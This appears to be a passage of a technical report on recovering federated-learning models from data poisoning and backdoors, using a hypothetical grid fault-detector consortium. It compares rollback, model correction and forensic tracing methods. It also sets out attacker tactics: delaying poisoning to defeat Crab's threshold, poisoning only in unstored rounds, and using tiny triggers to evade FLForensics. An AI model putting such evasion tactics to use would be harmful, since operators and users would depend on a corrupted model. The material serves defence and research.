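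For the fault detector, the coordinator would store 14 updates from each of 120 rounds, which reduces the storage for updates from 160 GB to about 67 GB. The models from those rounds add about 5 GB. The coordinator also has to hold all updates from the current window until it makes its selection.

This choice could disadvantage a member with unusual data, such as the distributor with long rural lines, because the coordinator would rarely store its updates.

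### How Crab chooses a checkpoint

Once the coordinator knows which clients were malicious, it estimates how much they affected each stored model. Crab defines the influence of a group of clients in a round as the weighted average of their updates minus the combined update from the previous stored round. The coordinator calculates this influence with and without the malicious clients. The length of the difference, added up over all stored rounds so far, is the model's sensitivity to them. The coordinator then returns to the latest stored round j that satisfies

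‖I₁ − I₁⁻‖ + … + ‖Iⱼ − Iⱼ⁻‖ ≤ β (‖I₁⁻‖ + … + ‖Iⱼ⁻‖)

Here I is the influence of all the clients with stored updates, I⁻ is the influence of the honest ones among them, and β is the threshold ratio, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.3. (Their formula omits the length bars on the right, but the comparison needs a single number there.)

An attacker can benefit from starting late because the sensitivity and the threshold are both running totals. Suppose the coordinator stores every round and the honest distributors' influence always has length 1. The attacker sends honest updates through round 119, each adding 0.1 to the sensitivity, and poisoned updates from round 120, each adding 1. By round 153, the sensitivity is 119 × 0.1 + 34 × 1 = 45.9, and the threshold is 0.3 × 153 = 45.9. The coordinator therefore chooses round 153, after 34 rounds of poison. The earlier honest rounds raised the threshold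 so much that the attack takes weeks or months to reach it, depending on how often the group runs a round.

The coordinator also treats a malicious client's influence as zero in any round where it did not store that client's update, even though it had already added the update to the model regardless of its direction. Jiang and colleagues argue that the client's effect was negligible in those rounds, but the coordinator selects which updates to store by direction alone.

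### How far back Crab went

Jiang and colleagues tested Crab with 20 clients and 40 rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They made 10%, 25% or 50% of the clients malicious. The attackers either planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square in the corner of an image or corrupted a tenth of the model's parameters.

In the hardest backdoor test on MNIST, with ten malicious clients, the poisoned model classified 46.7% of the test images correctly. Crab raised this to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining from scratch. With the same share of attackers, Crab reached 79.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 46.6% on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell to about 10%, roughly the rate expected for a clean model, because a tenth of the images belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

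If attackers are present from early in training, the most recent acceptable checkpoint is an old one. The coordinator typically returned to rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious, and to round 2 or 3 when half were. In a run of 200 rounds, these would correspond to rounds 25 to 35 and rounds 10 to 15.

Most of Crab's saving in these tests must have come from storing fewer rounds. The coordinator stored about 24 of the 40, so it had about 16 fewer rounds to rebuild than with full retraining. If the stored rounds were evenly spread, returning to round 6 instead of the beginning saved about four more. Rollback saves much more if a client turns malicious late, for example because an intruder takes over its training server, but Jiang and colleagues report no test of an attack that starts late.

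Their other tests show how much the settings matter. Raising the threshold ratio from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced accuracy only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5%, but at 0.9 accuracy fluctuated and fell noticeably. Storing 30% of the rounds instead of 60% gave the lowest accuracy and an attack success rate near 15%. Surprisingly, accuracy began to fall when the coordinator stored 80% of the clients' updates instead of 70%. An operator could not safely assume that these values suit grid recordings.

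### What Crab's guarantee covers

Jiang and colleagues call Crab a "certified" recovery method because they prove a limit on the distance between its model and a retrained one. The proof measures how far each model can move from a common starting point and adds the two distances:

‖Crab model − retrained model‖ ≤ ‖Crab model − checkpoint‖ + ‖retrained model − checkpoint‖

The "retrained" model in this proof starts from the rollback checkpoint, not from a new initial model. If the checkpoint contains a backdoor, both models start with it, so the limit cannot be used to determine whether the backdoor survives.

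The proof assumes that the slope of the error surface changes at a limited rate, that updates have a maximum size, and that the clients' gradients are correct on average. Unlike the proof for FedRecover, it does not require a bowl-shaped error surface, so it is more relevant to neural networks. However, the limit grows with the number of rounds, because both models can keep moving away from the checkpoint.

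The last step of the 2024 version also mistakenly replaces the sum of two square roots with the square root of the sum, which makes the limit too small. For example, √9 + √16 is 7, but √(9 + 16) is 5. The distributors would do better to rely on tests of the recovered model than on this guarantee.

### Stricter and finer ways to roll back

*SIFU* (Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues, 2022) proposed an earlier rule based on sensitivity. The rule is meant for clients who want to withdraw their data, so it counts honest contributions as well as poisoned ones. In every round, the coordinator measures how much each client changes the combined update and adds this to the client's running total. To remove a client, it returns to the latest model at which that client's total is still within a fixed budget. It then adds random noise to the parameters to hide the client's remaining influence, and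 the other clients continue training.

In the example above, the attacker's honest updates changed the combined update by 0.1 per round. With a budget of 3, the coordinator would return to round 30, even though the attack began in round 120. Crab's rule would choose round 153. Neither rule identifies the start of the attack, because both measure a client's influence, whether or not it was harmful. If the investigators have good evidence of when the attack began, they should rely on that evidence instead of either rule.

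A larger budget allows a return to a more recent checkpoint but requires proportionally more noise. Fraboni and colleagues also tried adding noise to the final model without rolling back. This worked fairly well on simple data, but on harder image sets the model needed so much noise that it could no longer learn properly. This is good evidence that the rollback step is valuable.

SIFU needs little storage. A client's total can only grow, so the coordinator needs to keep only one checkpoint per client, which takes 800 MB for the distributors. Clients that want to hide their updates can calculate their own totals, although a malicious client could underreport its total. The method also handles repeated removals. If the group expels a second distributor after a recovery, the coordinator searches the combined history of the original training and the recovery for a suitable model.

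For neural networks, the formal guarantee requires the coordinator to give older changes extra weight, because later training can magnify them. Fraboni and colleagues left out this weight in their experiments, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their neural-network results.

Another approach is to roll back only part of the model. In *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025), the coordinator compares the removed client's change to each parameter with the change the others made. Suppose a client with a weight of 0.1 changed a parameter by 0.5, and the combined change was 0.10. The others' average change was (0.10 − 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.9, or about 0.056. If the coordinator allows the client up to five times the others' change, the client's 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.28, so the coordinator returns that parameter to an earlier value. This preserves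 more of the recent learning than rolling back the whole model, but it combines parameters from different rounds that had not been used together, so the model may need further training.

### Rejecting a bad model at once

The group would not have to search for an old checkpoint if it tested every new model and discarded bad ones immediately. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposes having clients vote on each new model. After each round, the coordinator sends the new model and a series of recently accepted ones to a random group of clients. Each client runs the models on its own data and checks whether the error rate for any class has changed unusually. If enough clients object, the coordinator discards the new model and returns to the previous one. The clients judge only the combined model, so the method works with secure aggregation.

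The number of objections required to reject a model has to allow for dishonest votes and honest mistakes. Andreina and colleagues set it at ρ(n − m), where n is the number of voters, m the number of malicious voters, and ρ the share of honest voters who judge correctly. If all 20 distributors vote, three are malicious and 80% of the rest judge correctly, the threshold is 13.6, so the coordinator could reject a model after 13 objections. The three malicious voters and three or four mistaken ones would be too few to block a sound model.

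In tests with ten voters per round and 20 recent models for comparison, BaFFLe rejected every poisoned model and at most 4.3% of the sound ones. At that rate, the distributors would discard about nine sound rounds in 200. Detection depended heavily on the number of comparison models. With ten instead of 20, the voters missed every attack on a collection of handwritten characters. With 30, clients voting alone missed up to 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

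These attacks inserted a complete backdoor in a single round. An attacker who adds a little poison every round might escape notice, because each accepted model becomes part of the standard for the next vote. BaFFLe is also unreliable early in training, when even honest updates change the error rates sharply. In their test of early training, Andreina and colleagues switched it on only after 500 rounds, arguing that backdoors planted before then soon fade. The fault detector trains for only 200 rounds, although each round may improve the model more because every distributor takes part.

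*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) uses a simpler test. Clients report the new model's loss on their own data, and the coordinator restores the last approved checkpoint if the average loss has risen by more than 25%. It also lowers the reputation of every client in the bad round, so it is less likely to select them again. In an experiment with 12 clients and artificial data, one attacker sent random noise instead of updates. The method still reached an accuracy near 80%, while plain averaging failed completely.

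The average loss is a poor test for backdoors because they barely affect ordinary inputs. It is also easy to manipulate. If eight clients report a loss of 1.0 and a malicious ninth reports 3.5, the average is 1.28 and the coordinator discards a sound model. An attacker could instead raise the loss by 20% each round and have every model approved, because the coordinator compares each model only with the last approved one. The reputation scores would not help the distributors either, because all 20 take part in every round and would receive the same penalty.

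FedMAST, the detector from *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, also keeps the previous model if fewer than three updates pass in a suspicious round. However, it checks individual updates and does not test the new model on clients' data, so it needs access to each update, which secure aggregation prevents.

### What the group loses when conditions have changed

A rollback discards what the model has learned from honest clients since the checkpoint. If the distributors connected many solar farms between rounds 110 and 170, the checkpoint from round 110 was not trained on faults near them. The group can retrain the model on those faults if the companies still have the recordings. If the companies deleted recordings of faults from a severe storm after using them, the model cannot relearn those faults until similar ones occur.

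The stored history also becomes less useful when conditions change. Crab reuses the lengths of the old updates, which may be too short or too long if the data have changed since. Jiang and colleagues used fixed image collections, so their results do not show how serious the problem is.

Methods that test each new model can flag a real change as an attack. When the distributors' data begins to include faults near the new solar farms, the average loss may rise by more than 25% even though nobody has poisoned the model. The coordinator would then restore an older checkpoint that is no better at recognising those faults. BaFFLe has a similar weakness, because a model that has just learned about the new faults may differ sharply from the accepted ones. Andreina and colleagues warn that comparison models that are too old can cause voters to reject a real improvement. Before rejecting a model, the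 distributors would need to check whether anything had changed on their networks.

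## The case for correcting the current model without going back

Rebuilding and rollback both depend on old models and updates, which a coordinator may not have kept. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, add that storing every update is itself a risk, because an intruder who broke into the server could use the updates to reconstruct clients' private data. They also object that nobody can safely use the poisoned model while the group trains a new one. They instead propose starting from the latest model, removing what the attacker put into it, and letting the honest clients repair any side effects in a few rounds of training.

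The coordinator has to correct the model without the attacker's help. *f-fum* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive unlearning. In active unlearning, the departing client uses its own data to help remove its contribution, but a hostile distributor has no reason to do so.

### Why honest training alone is not enough

Expelling the attacker and continuing to train would be the easiest correction, but it may not remove the attack's effect. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks in which half of the clients in an attack round were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify one particular image. The effect persisted ten rounds after the attack stopped, even when the coordinator combined updates using the median or the trimmed mean.

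Their explanation, reduced to one parameter and one training step, is:

remaining poison = (1 − ηH) × previous poison

Here η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the honest clients' error. If η is 0.1 and H is 2, each step removes a fifth of the remaining poison, and about 11% is left after ten steps. Where the error surface is flat, H is zero and the poison remains. The distributors' honest recordings contain no ripple, so their error is probably flat along the parameters that matter only for the ripple.

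Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found something similar in centralised training. On a simple regression task, training on clean data moved the model almost at right angles to the direction that would have removed the poison. After an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, further training on clean data raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model, but it typically failed against targeted attacks.

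Sun and colleagues propose that honest clients add random noise during training to the parameters with almost no curvature. This removed the effect in one round when the clients had similar data and within five when they did not, and it reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points. The coordinator does not need stored updates or the attacker's identity. However, every honest distributor would have to change its training software, and the tests covered errors on one or ten chosen images, not a trigger that works on any input.

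### Subtracting the attacker's updates

Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed an early method that needs no work from the clients at all. During training, the coordinator keeps a running total of each client's updates, which takes 800 MB for the 20 distributors. When it expels distributor i after round T, it calculates

corrected model = current model − pᵢ × (Δᵢ(1) + Δᵢ(2) + … + Δᵢ(T))

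Subtracting the attacker's past updates from the current model gives the same result as replaying the whole history with those updates set to zero. Both are wrong because the honest clients computed their later updates on a poisoned model. Suppose the attacker raises a parameter by 1 and honest training then removes a fifth of the remaining excess in each round. After ten rounds, only 0.11 of the excess is left, so subtracting the original 1 makes the parameter 0.89 too low. If the loss is flat in the direction of the attacker's change, honest training removes none of the excess and subtraction is exact.

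This suggests that subtracting the attacker's updates should remove a backdoor but damage what honest clients have been correcting. It also discards anything useful the model learned from those updates. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in most of their tests, which had ten clients with similar data, one of them malicious from the first round. The figures are percentages.

| Model | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Traffic signs: accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: attack success |
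|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 84.1 | 96.2 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 100 |
| After further honest training only | 84.2 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 92.2 | 100 |
| After subtraction | 32.9 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 5.6 |
| After subtraction and distillation | 84.8 | 2.2 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 7.5 |
| Retrained | 84.3 | 3.8 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 8.9 |

Subtraction hardly hurt the film-review model, perhaps because the clients had only fine-tuned an existing language model and so had less to lose.

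Distillation repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the poisoned one. The coordinator runs both models on the same unlabelled inputs, then adjusts the damaged model until its output probabilities match the poisoned model's. The poisoned model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so the damaged model relearns normal behaviour and is never trained on the backdoor's outputs. To pass on more detail, the coordinator softens the probabilities by dividing both models' raw scores by a "temperature". For example, scores of 4 for "fault" and 0 for "no fault" give probabilities of 98% and 2%, but at a temperature of 4 they give 73% and 27%.

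The method depends on how accurately the poisoned model handles ordinary inputs. If the attacker has made the detector miss common faults, distillation copies that error too. *FedTrident* (2026), which uses similar running totals to correct a road-condition model, notes that Wu and colleagues designed their method for backdoors, not for attacks that mislabel ordinary images.

### FAUN: subtracting an exaggerated attack

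Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, use only recent updates. Their method, FAUN, has four steps:

1. The coordinator averages each malicious client's last ten updates, which smooths out differences between rounds.
2. It searches for a small addition to that average that would do the most damage on a clean data set of its own. The search takes 30 steps, and the length of the addition may not exceed 1.
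3. It averages the exaggerated updates of all the malicious clients and subtracts the result from the model. In the same round, it adds the honest clients' new updates. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds.
4. The honest clients continue ordinary training, for 50 rounds in all.

For a single attacker, the calculation in each of the first ten rounds is

new model = current model + combined honest update − (a + d)

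where a is the attacker's average update and d is the addition that makes the error on clean data largest at the point "current model + a + d". (The published formula has a sign problem. Zhao and colleagues define updates as gradients, which the coordinator subtracts in normal training, but they subtract the attacker's gradients during recovery as well. That would repeat the attack. Their explanation of the method requires the opposite sign, which is used here.)

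The honest updates in step 3 keep the model usable. In a small demonstration with two classes of points, Karimian and colleagues pushed a model away from poisoned examples without also training it on good ones. The boundary between the classes collapsed, and repairing it amounted to retraining.

Zhao and colleagues tested FAUN with 20 clients, six of them malicious, after 200 rounds of training. The attacks were Trim, which lowers overall accuracy, and a backdoor. AG News is a collection of news articles in four categories. The figures are percentages.

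| Data set | Accuracy after Trim attack: poisoned | FAUN | Retrained | Backdoor success: poisoned | FAUN | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.4 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| AG News | 56.8 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy recovers mainly through the honest training, so the rise from 31.3% to 82.2% is weak evidence for the subtraction. The backdoor results are stronger. On MNIST, two rounds of subtraction brought the backdoor's success rate below 10%, and eight or more brought it below 1%.

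It is less clear how much the worst-case search helps against backdoors. The clean data contain no trigger, so the search finds changes that harm ordinary accuracy, which a backdoor does not reduce. Most of the correction may come from the attacker's averaged updates.

For the fault detector, the coordinator would have to keep the last ten updates from all 20 distributors, because it doesn't know which one it will expel. That takes 8 GB of storage instead of 160 GB. Client work falls less sharply. Fifty rounds with 19 distributors take 950 client-rounds, which is a quarter of full retraining but more than the 627 to 798 that FedRecover's schedule requires.

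The coordinator would also have to match the number of subtractions to the length of the attack. A distributor with a weight of 0.05 that attacks in all 200 rounds adds the equivalent of ten full updates to the model, which ten rounds of subtraction would roughly cancel. If it attacks in only 40 rounds, it adds the equivalent of two, so ten subtractions remove five times what it added, and the honest clients then have to repair the damage from the excess.

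### FedUP: deleting the disputed weights

Romandini and colleagues need updates from the last round only. In their method, FedUP, the coordinator averages the models that the malicious clients sent in that round, and separately averages those from the honest clients. It then gives every weight, meaning every multiplying parameter in the network, a score:

score = (malicious average − honest average)² × size of the weight in the shared model

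Suppose the two averages are 0.9 and 0.8 for one weight, whose shared value is 0.8. Its score is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. For another weight, the averages are 1.0 and 0.5 and the shared value is 0.6, so the score is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The second weight is both disputed and influential, so the coordinator sets it to zero. (The published algorithm multiplies by the signed value, which would rank every negative weight last, but the text makes clear that size is what counts.)

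The coordinator applies the deletions to the average of the honest models, which already excludes the attackers' last contribution. It deletes about 10% of the weights in each main layer if the clients have similar data, and about 5% if they don't, because dissimilar data make honest and malicious changes harder to tell apart. The honest clients then train for a few rounds to replace what the model lost.

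In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5 to 20 clients, of which 30% to just under half were malicious, FedUP cut a backdoor's success rate from 73–93% to 2–5%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within two percentage points of its earlier level. Recovery took one to three rounds, while retraining took 23 to 56.

Comparing the two groups mattered. Romandini and colleagues found that deleting weights at random left much of the backdoor in place. Deleting the malicious clients' largest weights without looking at the honest clients' weights removed the backdoor, but accuracy usually took eight to ten rounds to recover and sometimes never fully did.

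One proposed upper limit on the recovery time is the number of rounds for retraining multiplied by the share of weights deleted. Recovery stayed within this limit in 29 of 30 tests of malicious clients. For the fault detector, deleting 5% of the weights would give a limit of ten rounds, or 190 client-rounds, far fewer than FAUN or FedRecover would need. The coordinator would need to store only 800 MB of updates.

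### Can the backdoor come back?

These methods all rely on honest training or distillation to restore accuracy after the removal. Li and colleagues, who developed FedCARE, found that this step can undo the removal. They had the departing client use its own data to erase a backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model. After the other clients resumed ordinary training, the attack success rate was 45.8%. In Wu and colleagues' test, by contrast, ordinary training after subtraction restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 and left the attack success rate at 0.6%. The two teams used different networks and removal methods, so it is hard to say which result the distributors should expect.

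Li and colleagues prevented the return with two safeguards. The clients retrained only the final part of the network, and the coordinator removed any part of their combined update that pointed back towards the old model. If the old model lay in the direction (1, 0) and the combined update was (3, 4), the coordinator would apply only (0, 4). With both safeguards, attack success was zero. The removal step in FedCARE needs the client's cooperation, so it does not suit a hostile client. A coordinator could still try the safeguards after FAUN or FedUP.

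### Clean data at the coordinator

FAUN needs a small clean data set, and Wu and colleagues' method needs unlabelled inputs, but FedUP needs neither. Zhao and colleagues consider it reasonable for a server to collect such data, but Romandini and colleagues reply that servers often can't. The distributors formed their group because they could not pool their recordings, so the coordinator may have to use simulated faults or a few recordings that members agree to release.

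Such a set could easily be unrepresentative. *XFED* (2026) shows that FLTrust, an aggregation rule that relies on clean data at the server, loses both accuracy and protection when the mix of classes in that data is skewed. A set with few rural faults could similarly cause FAUN to misidentify which changes are harmful. Distillation tolerates some contamination. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues could include the trigger in up to 10% of inputs before the backdoor began to return.

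### Mistaken identities and changing behaviour

If investigators miss one member of a group of attackers, the backdoor may still work. Wu and colleagues had four clients each plant a quarter of a trigger. The complete trigger still worked after they removed one client's contribution, and they had to remove at least two to disable it. Retraining can also fail when some of the attack goes undetected. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a study of centralised training, found that retraining failed when investigators had identified only 80% of the manipulated data, but that one correction method removed a simple backdoor with 10% identified.

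FedUP did limited harm when the coordinator accused the wrong client. Accuracy on that client's own data fell from 87–99% to 80–86%, while general accuracy fell by at most two points. Romandini and colleagues argue that an honest client's weights lie close to the honest average, so the coordinator deletes little that matters. This argument is less reassuring for the distributor with long rural lines, whose weights may differ from the average because it has recorded faults that no other client has.

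Relying on recent updates creates a different weakness. Zhao and colleagues assume that attackers push the model in a consistent direction, and Romandini and colleagues tested removal only in rounds when the attackers were active. But suppose a distributor poisons the detector in rounds 120 to 150, then behaves honestly until the coordinator expels it after round 170. FAUN would subtract its last ten updates, which contain only useful learning, and could leave the backdoor in place. FedUP would find no malicious changes in round 170 to delete.

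A running total covers the whole attack, but in this example it would combine all 31 poisoned updates with 139 honest ones, and the coordinator could not separate them.

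## The case for a full training log kept by the coordinator

A coordinator that had stored each distributor's updates separately, round by round, could subtract the 31 poisoned ones and keep the 139 honest ones. Supporters of a full training log argue that nobody can undo an attack, or hold anyone responsible for it, without knowing who contributed what and when. They want the coordinator to keep the log because every model and update already passes through the coordinator.

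The survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) explains why investigators rarely have this evidence. In ordinary training, one organisation holds the data, the training records and the model, so it can trace a fault to a particular data source. Many federated systems, however, keep no joint history of data, models and updates.

### What the log contains

For the fault detector, a full log would have five kinds of entry.

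| Entry | What the coordinator records | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Each organisation's approval, key and permissions, and any requests the coordinator refused | Who could have influenced the model |
| Model versions | The model at the start of each round, and which clients received it | What each client was responding to |
| Selected clients | Which clients the coordinator invited, and which replied late or not at all | When each client could have acted |
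| Updates | Each update with its arrival time, the number of recordings behind it, and the client's reported error and training settings | What each client contributed |
| Aggregation decisions | The rule, its settings and weights, and which updates it discarded | Which contributions reached the model |

The aggregation decisions are easy to overlook. If the coordinator uses Krum, it adopts one update per round and ignores the other 19. Investigators who had only the updates might therefore blame a distributor for an update that never reached the model.

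Existing software records much of this. Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, describe a hospital platform that records approvals, fixes the list of participants when training starts, and keeps every version of the software, settings and results. They also judged that, of 14 other frameworks, six keep approvals, versions, participants and models fully traceable, seven do so partly and one not at all. They tested their own platform only with simulated hospitals on a single server, but plan to use it in ten real ones. These records identify the participants, but tracing a backdoor also requires their individual updates.

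### Tracing one wrong answer back to a client

Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics, which starts from a single input that a deployed model has misclassified. Suppose an engineer finds a damaged line that the fault detector missed, and the recording contains an odd ripple. The coordinator takes that recording, x, and the wrong label, y ("no fault").

The loss ℓ(x, y; w) measures how far the model w is from giving the answer y to the input x. A client that lowered this loss made the wrong answer more likely. For a small change to the model, the loss changes by roughly its gradient multiplied by that change. The coordinator therefore estimates what each client's update would have done on its own, and adds up the results over the stored rounds:

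sᵢ = − Σ α(t) ∇ℓ(x, y; w(t)) · Δᵢ(t)

The sum covers every stored round t in which client i took part. The symbol ∇ℓ is the gradient, α(t) is the number by which the coordinator multiplies the combined update before adding it to the model, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The minus sign makes the score positive for clients that promoted the wrong answer. In their tests, Jia and colleagues first scaled every update to length 1 so that its size did not affect the score.

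An honest distributor can also have a high attack score, sᵢ. If its network rarely fails, it trains mostly on recordings labelled "no fault", so its updates push the model towards that answer for almost any input. The coordinator therefore also calculates a label score, s′ᵢ, using the same formula on an ordinary input with the same label. A distributor with few faults scores high on both inputs, while an attacker scores high mainly on the ripple. If the coordinator has no real recording for the ordinary input, it can use random noise, which worked almost as well in the tests.

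The coordinator then groups clients with similar pairs of scores using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not require the number of groups to be set in advance. Any group with a positive average attack score is a suspect. For each suspect group, the coordinator divides the total label score by the total attack score. It accuses the groups whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups combined.

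Suppose the model has three parameters. Raising parameter 1 makes it answer "no fault" more often on every input, raising parameter 2 has this effect only when the ripple is present, and parameter 3 doesn't affect the answer in either case. In one round, α is 1 and the gradient is (−1, −10, 0) for the ripple recording and (−2, 0, 0) for an ordinary quiet recording.

| Distributor | Update | Attack score | Label score | Ratio |
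|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 8.6 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| Honest, few faults | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest, many faults | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | none |

The attacker's attack score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.6. If each distributor stands for a group, the distributor with many faults is not a suspect because its attack score is not positive. The combined ratio for the other two is (1.2 + 2) / (8.6 + 1) = 0.33, so the coordinator accuses the attacker and clears the distributor with few faults.

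### How accurate the tracing was

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, tweets and fruit photographs. A fifth of the clients were malicious and used the scaling, ALIE or edge attack. In all 15 combinations of dataset and attack, FLForensics classified 95 to 100% of the clients correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. Without the label score, it wrongly flagged 12.5% of the honest clients on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack, so the score is worth calculating.

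The coordinator does not have to store every round. On CIFAR-10, where training took 1,500 rounds, FLForensics made no mistakes with 150 or 50 stored rounds. With ten, it found every attacker but wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest clients. If the distributors stored every tenth round, they would have 20 rounds of models and updates, or about 17 GB.

However, an attacker who knew that schedule could behave honestly in every tenth round and poison the rest. Jia and colleagues do not report testing this. The distributors could avoid the problem by storing all 200 rounds, or by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

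They did test several other ways to evade FLForensics, using the scaling attack on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages.

| Attacker's method | Attack success rate | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack in each round with 50% probability | 54.5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Attack in each round with 20% probability | 20.0 | 35 | 1.3 |
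| Attack in every tenth round | 11.6 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Put the trigger in random places | 10.2 | 30 | 0 |
| Use a trigger of 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1 | 100 | 12.5 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker must choose between succeeding and escaping detection. This is less reassuring for a model that detects substation faults than for one that classifies photographs, because an attacker who can hide one fault in five, and can try repeatedly, may not need a higher success rate.

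In the CIFAR-10 test with the edge attack, FLForensics missed two of the 20 malicious clients, but retraining without the other 18 still cut the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. The method does not work for untargeted poisoning, which degrades the model on inputs in general. A misclassified input is then no different from an ordinary one, so the two scores cannot separate the attackers from the honest clients.

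### Tools that inspect or replay the training

FLDetector does not need a misclassified input, so a coordinator could use it at any time to check the logged updates for consistency. However, it classified more than 80% of the clients correctly in only two of the same 15 combinations of data and attack. Labeling every client benign would have been 80% accurate, since a fifth of the clients were malicious. The attacks were all targeted, so these results do not rule out using FLDetector against untargeted ones.

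*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) adapts the debugger, a standard tool for stepping through a program to find errors, to federated learning. The coordinator stores each client's model, reported errors and training settings. While live training continues, an engineer can move backwards and forwards through a copy of the training run, or open a single round to see how the shared model changes as each client's model is added. Once the engineer has identified a faulty client, the coordinator recalculates the model for that round without it and resumes training from there, which is a form of rollback. Recording the data made combining updates take 48% longer, but the extra time was only about 1.2% of the training time in a round.

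To find the faulty client, FedDebug feeds random inputs to all the clients' models and records which neurons, the small computing units of a network, activate. It then leaves out each client in turn and flags the one whose removal leaves the group with the most active neurons in common. With 10 to 50 clients, this always identified a single faulty client whose labels were all wrong. When two to seven of 50 clients were faulty, accuracy was 96 to 100% on one type of network but only 50 to 80% on another. Gill and colleagues tested wrong labels, not backdoors. Random inputs contain no ripple, so the attacker's model might react to them much as the honest clients' models do.

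FedDebug is also unreliable when clients hold different mixes of labels. In *TraceFL*, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) tested FedDebug, their own earlier tool, in that setting with ten clients, one of which had mislabelled a class. It found the faulty client in 32% of cases on average, and in none of the cases on two sets of medical images with the most uneven mixes.

Their newer tool, TraceFL, found the faulty client in 99% of cases. It starts from a single prediction and splits each neuron's part in it among the clients:

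client's contribution = neuron's influence on the answer × pᵢ × neuron's output with client i's weights

Here pᵢ is the client's share of the training data. TraceFL sums each client's contributions across all the neurons, giving more weight to later layers, and ranks the clients by their totals. For correct predictions, Gill and colleagues count the ranking as right if the top client holds data with the predicted label. By that standard, ranking the distributor with few faults first would be correct for any quiet recording. That distributor might also rank high when the detector misses a fault, and TraceFL has no label score that could clear it of blame.

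TraceFL examines the clients' complete models from one round. Once the backdoor is in the shared model, even honest distributors send back models that contain most of the poison, so investigators would have to look for the round in which the backdoor first appeared. FLForensics avoids this problem because it examines only the changes that each client made.

### What a record of each request adds

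All these tools depend on the log identifying the sender correctly. If an intruder steals a distributor's login details, the coordinator may record the intruder's updates under the distributor's name.

Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, propose a gateway that checks every request. Before a training session starts, each organisation's administrator signs a token that lists what a member may do in it, such as fetching the model or submitting an update. The member also signs each request with its own secret key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

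The gateway records the session, operation, time, decision and reason for every request, including those it refuses. It also records hashes of the token and the request. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, so investigators can check whether a stored update matches the request the gateway admitted. Records of refusals can reveal that someone tried to submit an update without permission.

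The checks add almost no delay. In a prototype that trained on MNIST, each check took 0.26 milliseconds. The distributors would make 8,000 requests to fetch models and submit updates over 200 rounds, so the checks would take about two seconds in total. Fenoglio and Treleaven confirmed that the gateway refused requests with missing permissions or invalid signatures, but they did not test it in a working consortium.

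An attacker who controls a distributor's training server can probably sign requests with that distributor's key, and the gateway would admit the poisoned updates because it does not check their content. The log would then show which server the updates came from, but not who poisoned them. The distributor may be a victim of the attack, and should be treated as one until the group knows more.

### The risk of accusing an honest distributor

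Even a low error rate matters when most members are honest. If FLForensics accused 3.8% of honest clients, an investigation with 19 honest distributors and one attacker would accuse an average of 0.7 honest ones. An accused distributor would then be only somewhat more likely to be guilty than innocent. The distributor with long rural lines is at particular risk of a false accusation because its honest updates already look unusual.

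Some of the tools also produce a suspect when no client is at fault. FedDebug's search always leaves one client outside the best-matching group. In FLForensics, the combined ratio is an average of the suspect groups' ratios, so at least one group's ratio must be at or below it. The coordinator therefore has to establish first that the wrong answer came from an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest treating a wrong answer as an ordinary mistake if every suspect group's ratio is between 0.2 and 5. This test correctly identified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

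In a small consortium, the coordinator can also accuse honest distributors. Jia and colleagues set HDBSCAN to form groups of at least seven clients, so it treats a lone attacker among 20 distributors as an outlier. The combined ratio excludes outliers. If the only suspect group is the honest distributors with few faults, its ratio equals the combined ratio and the coordinator accuses all of them.

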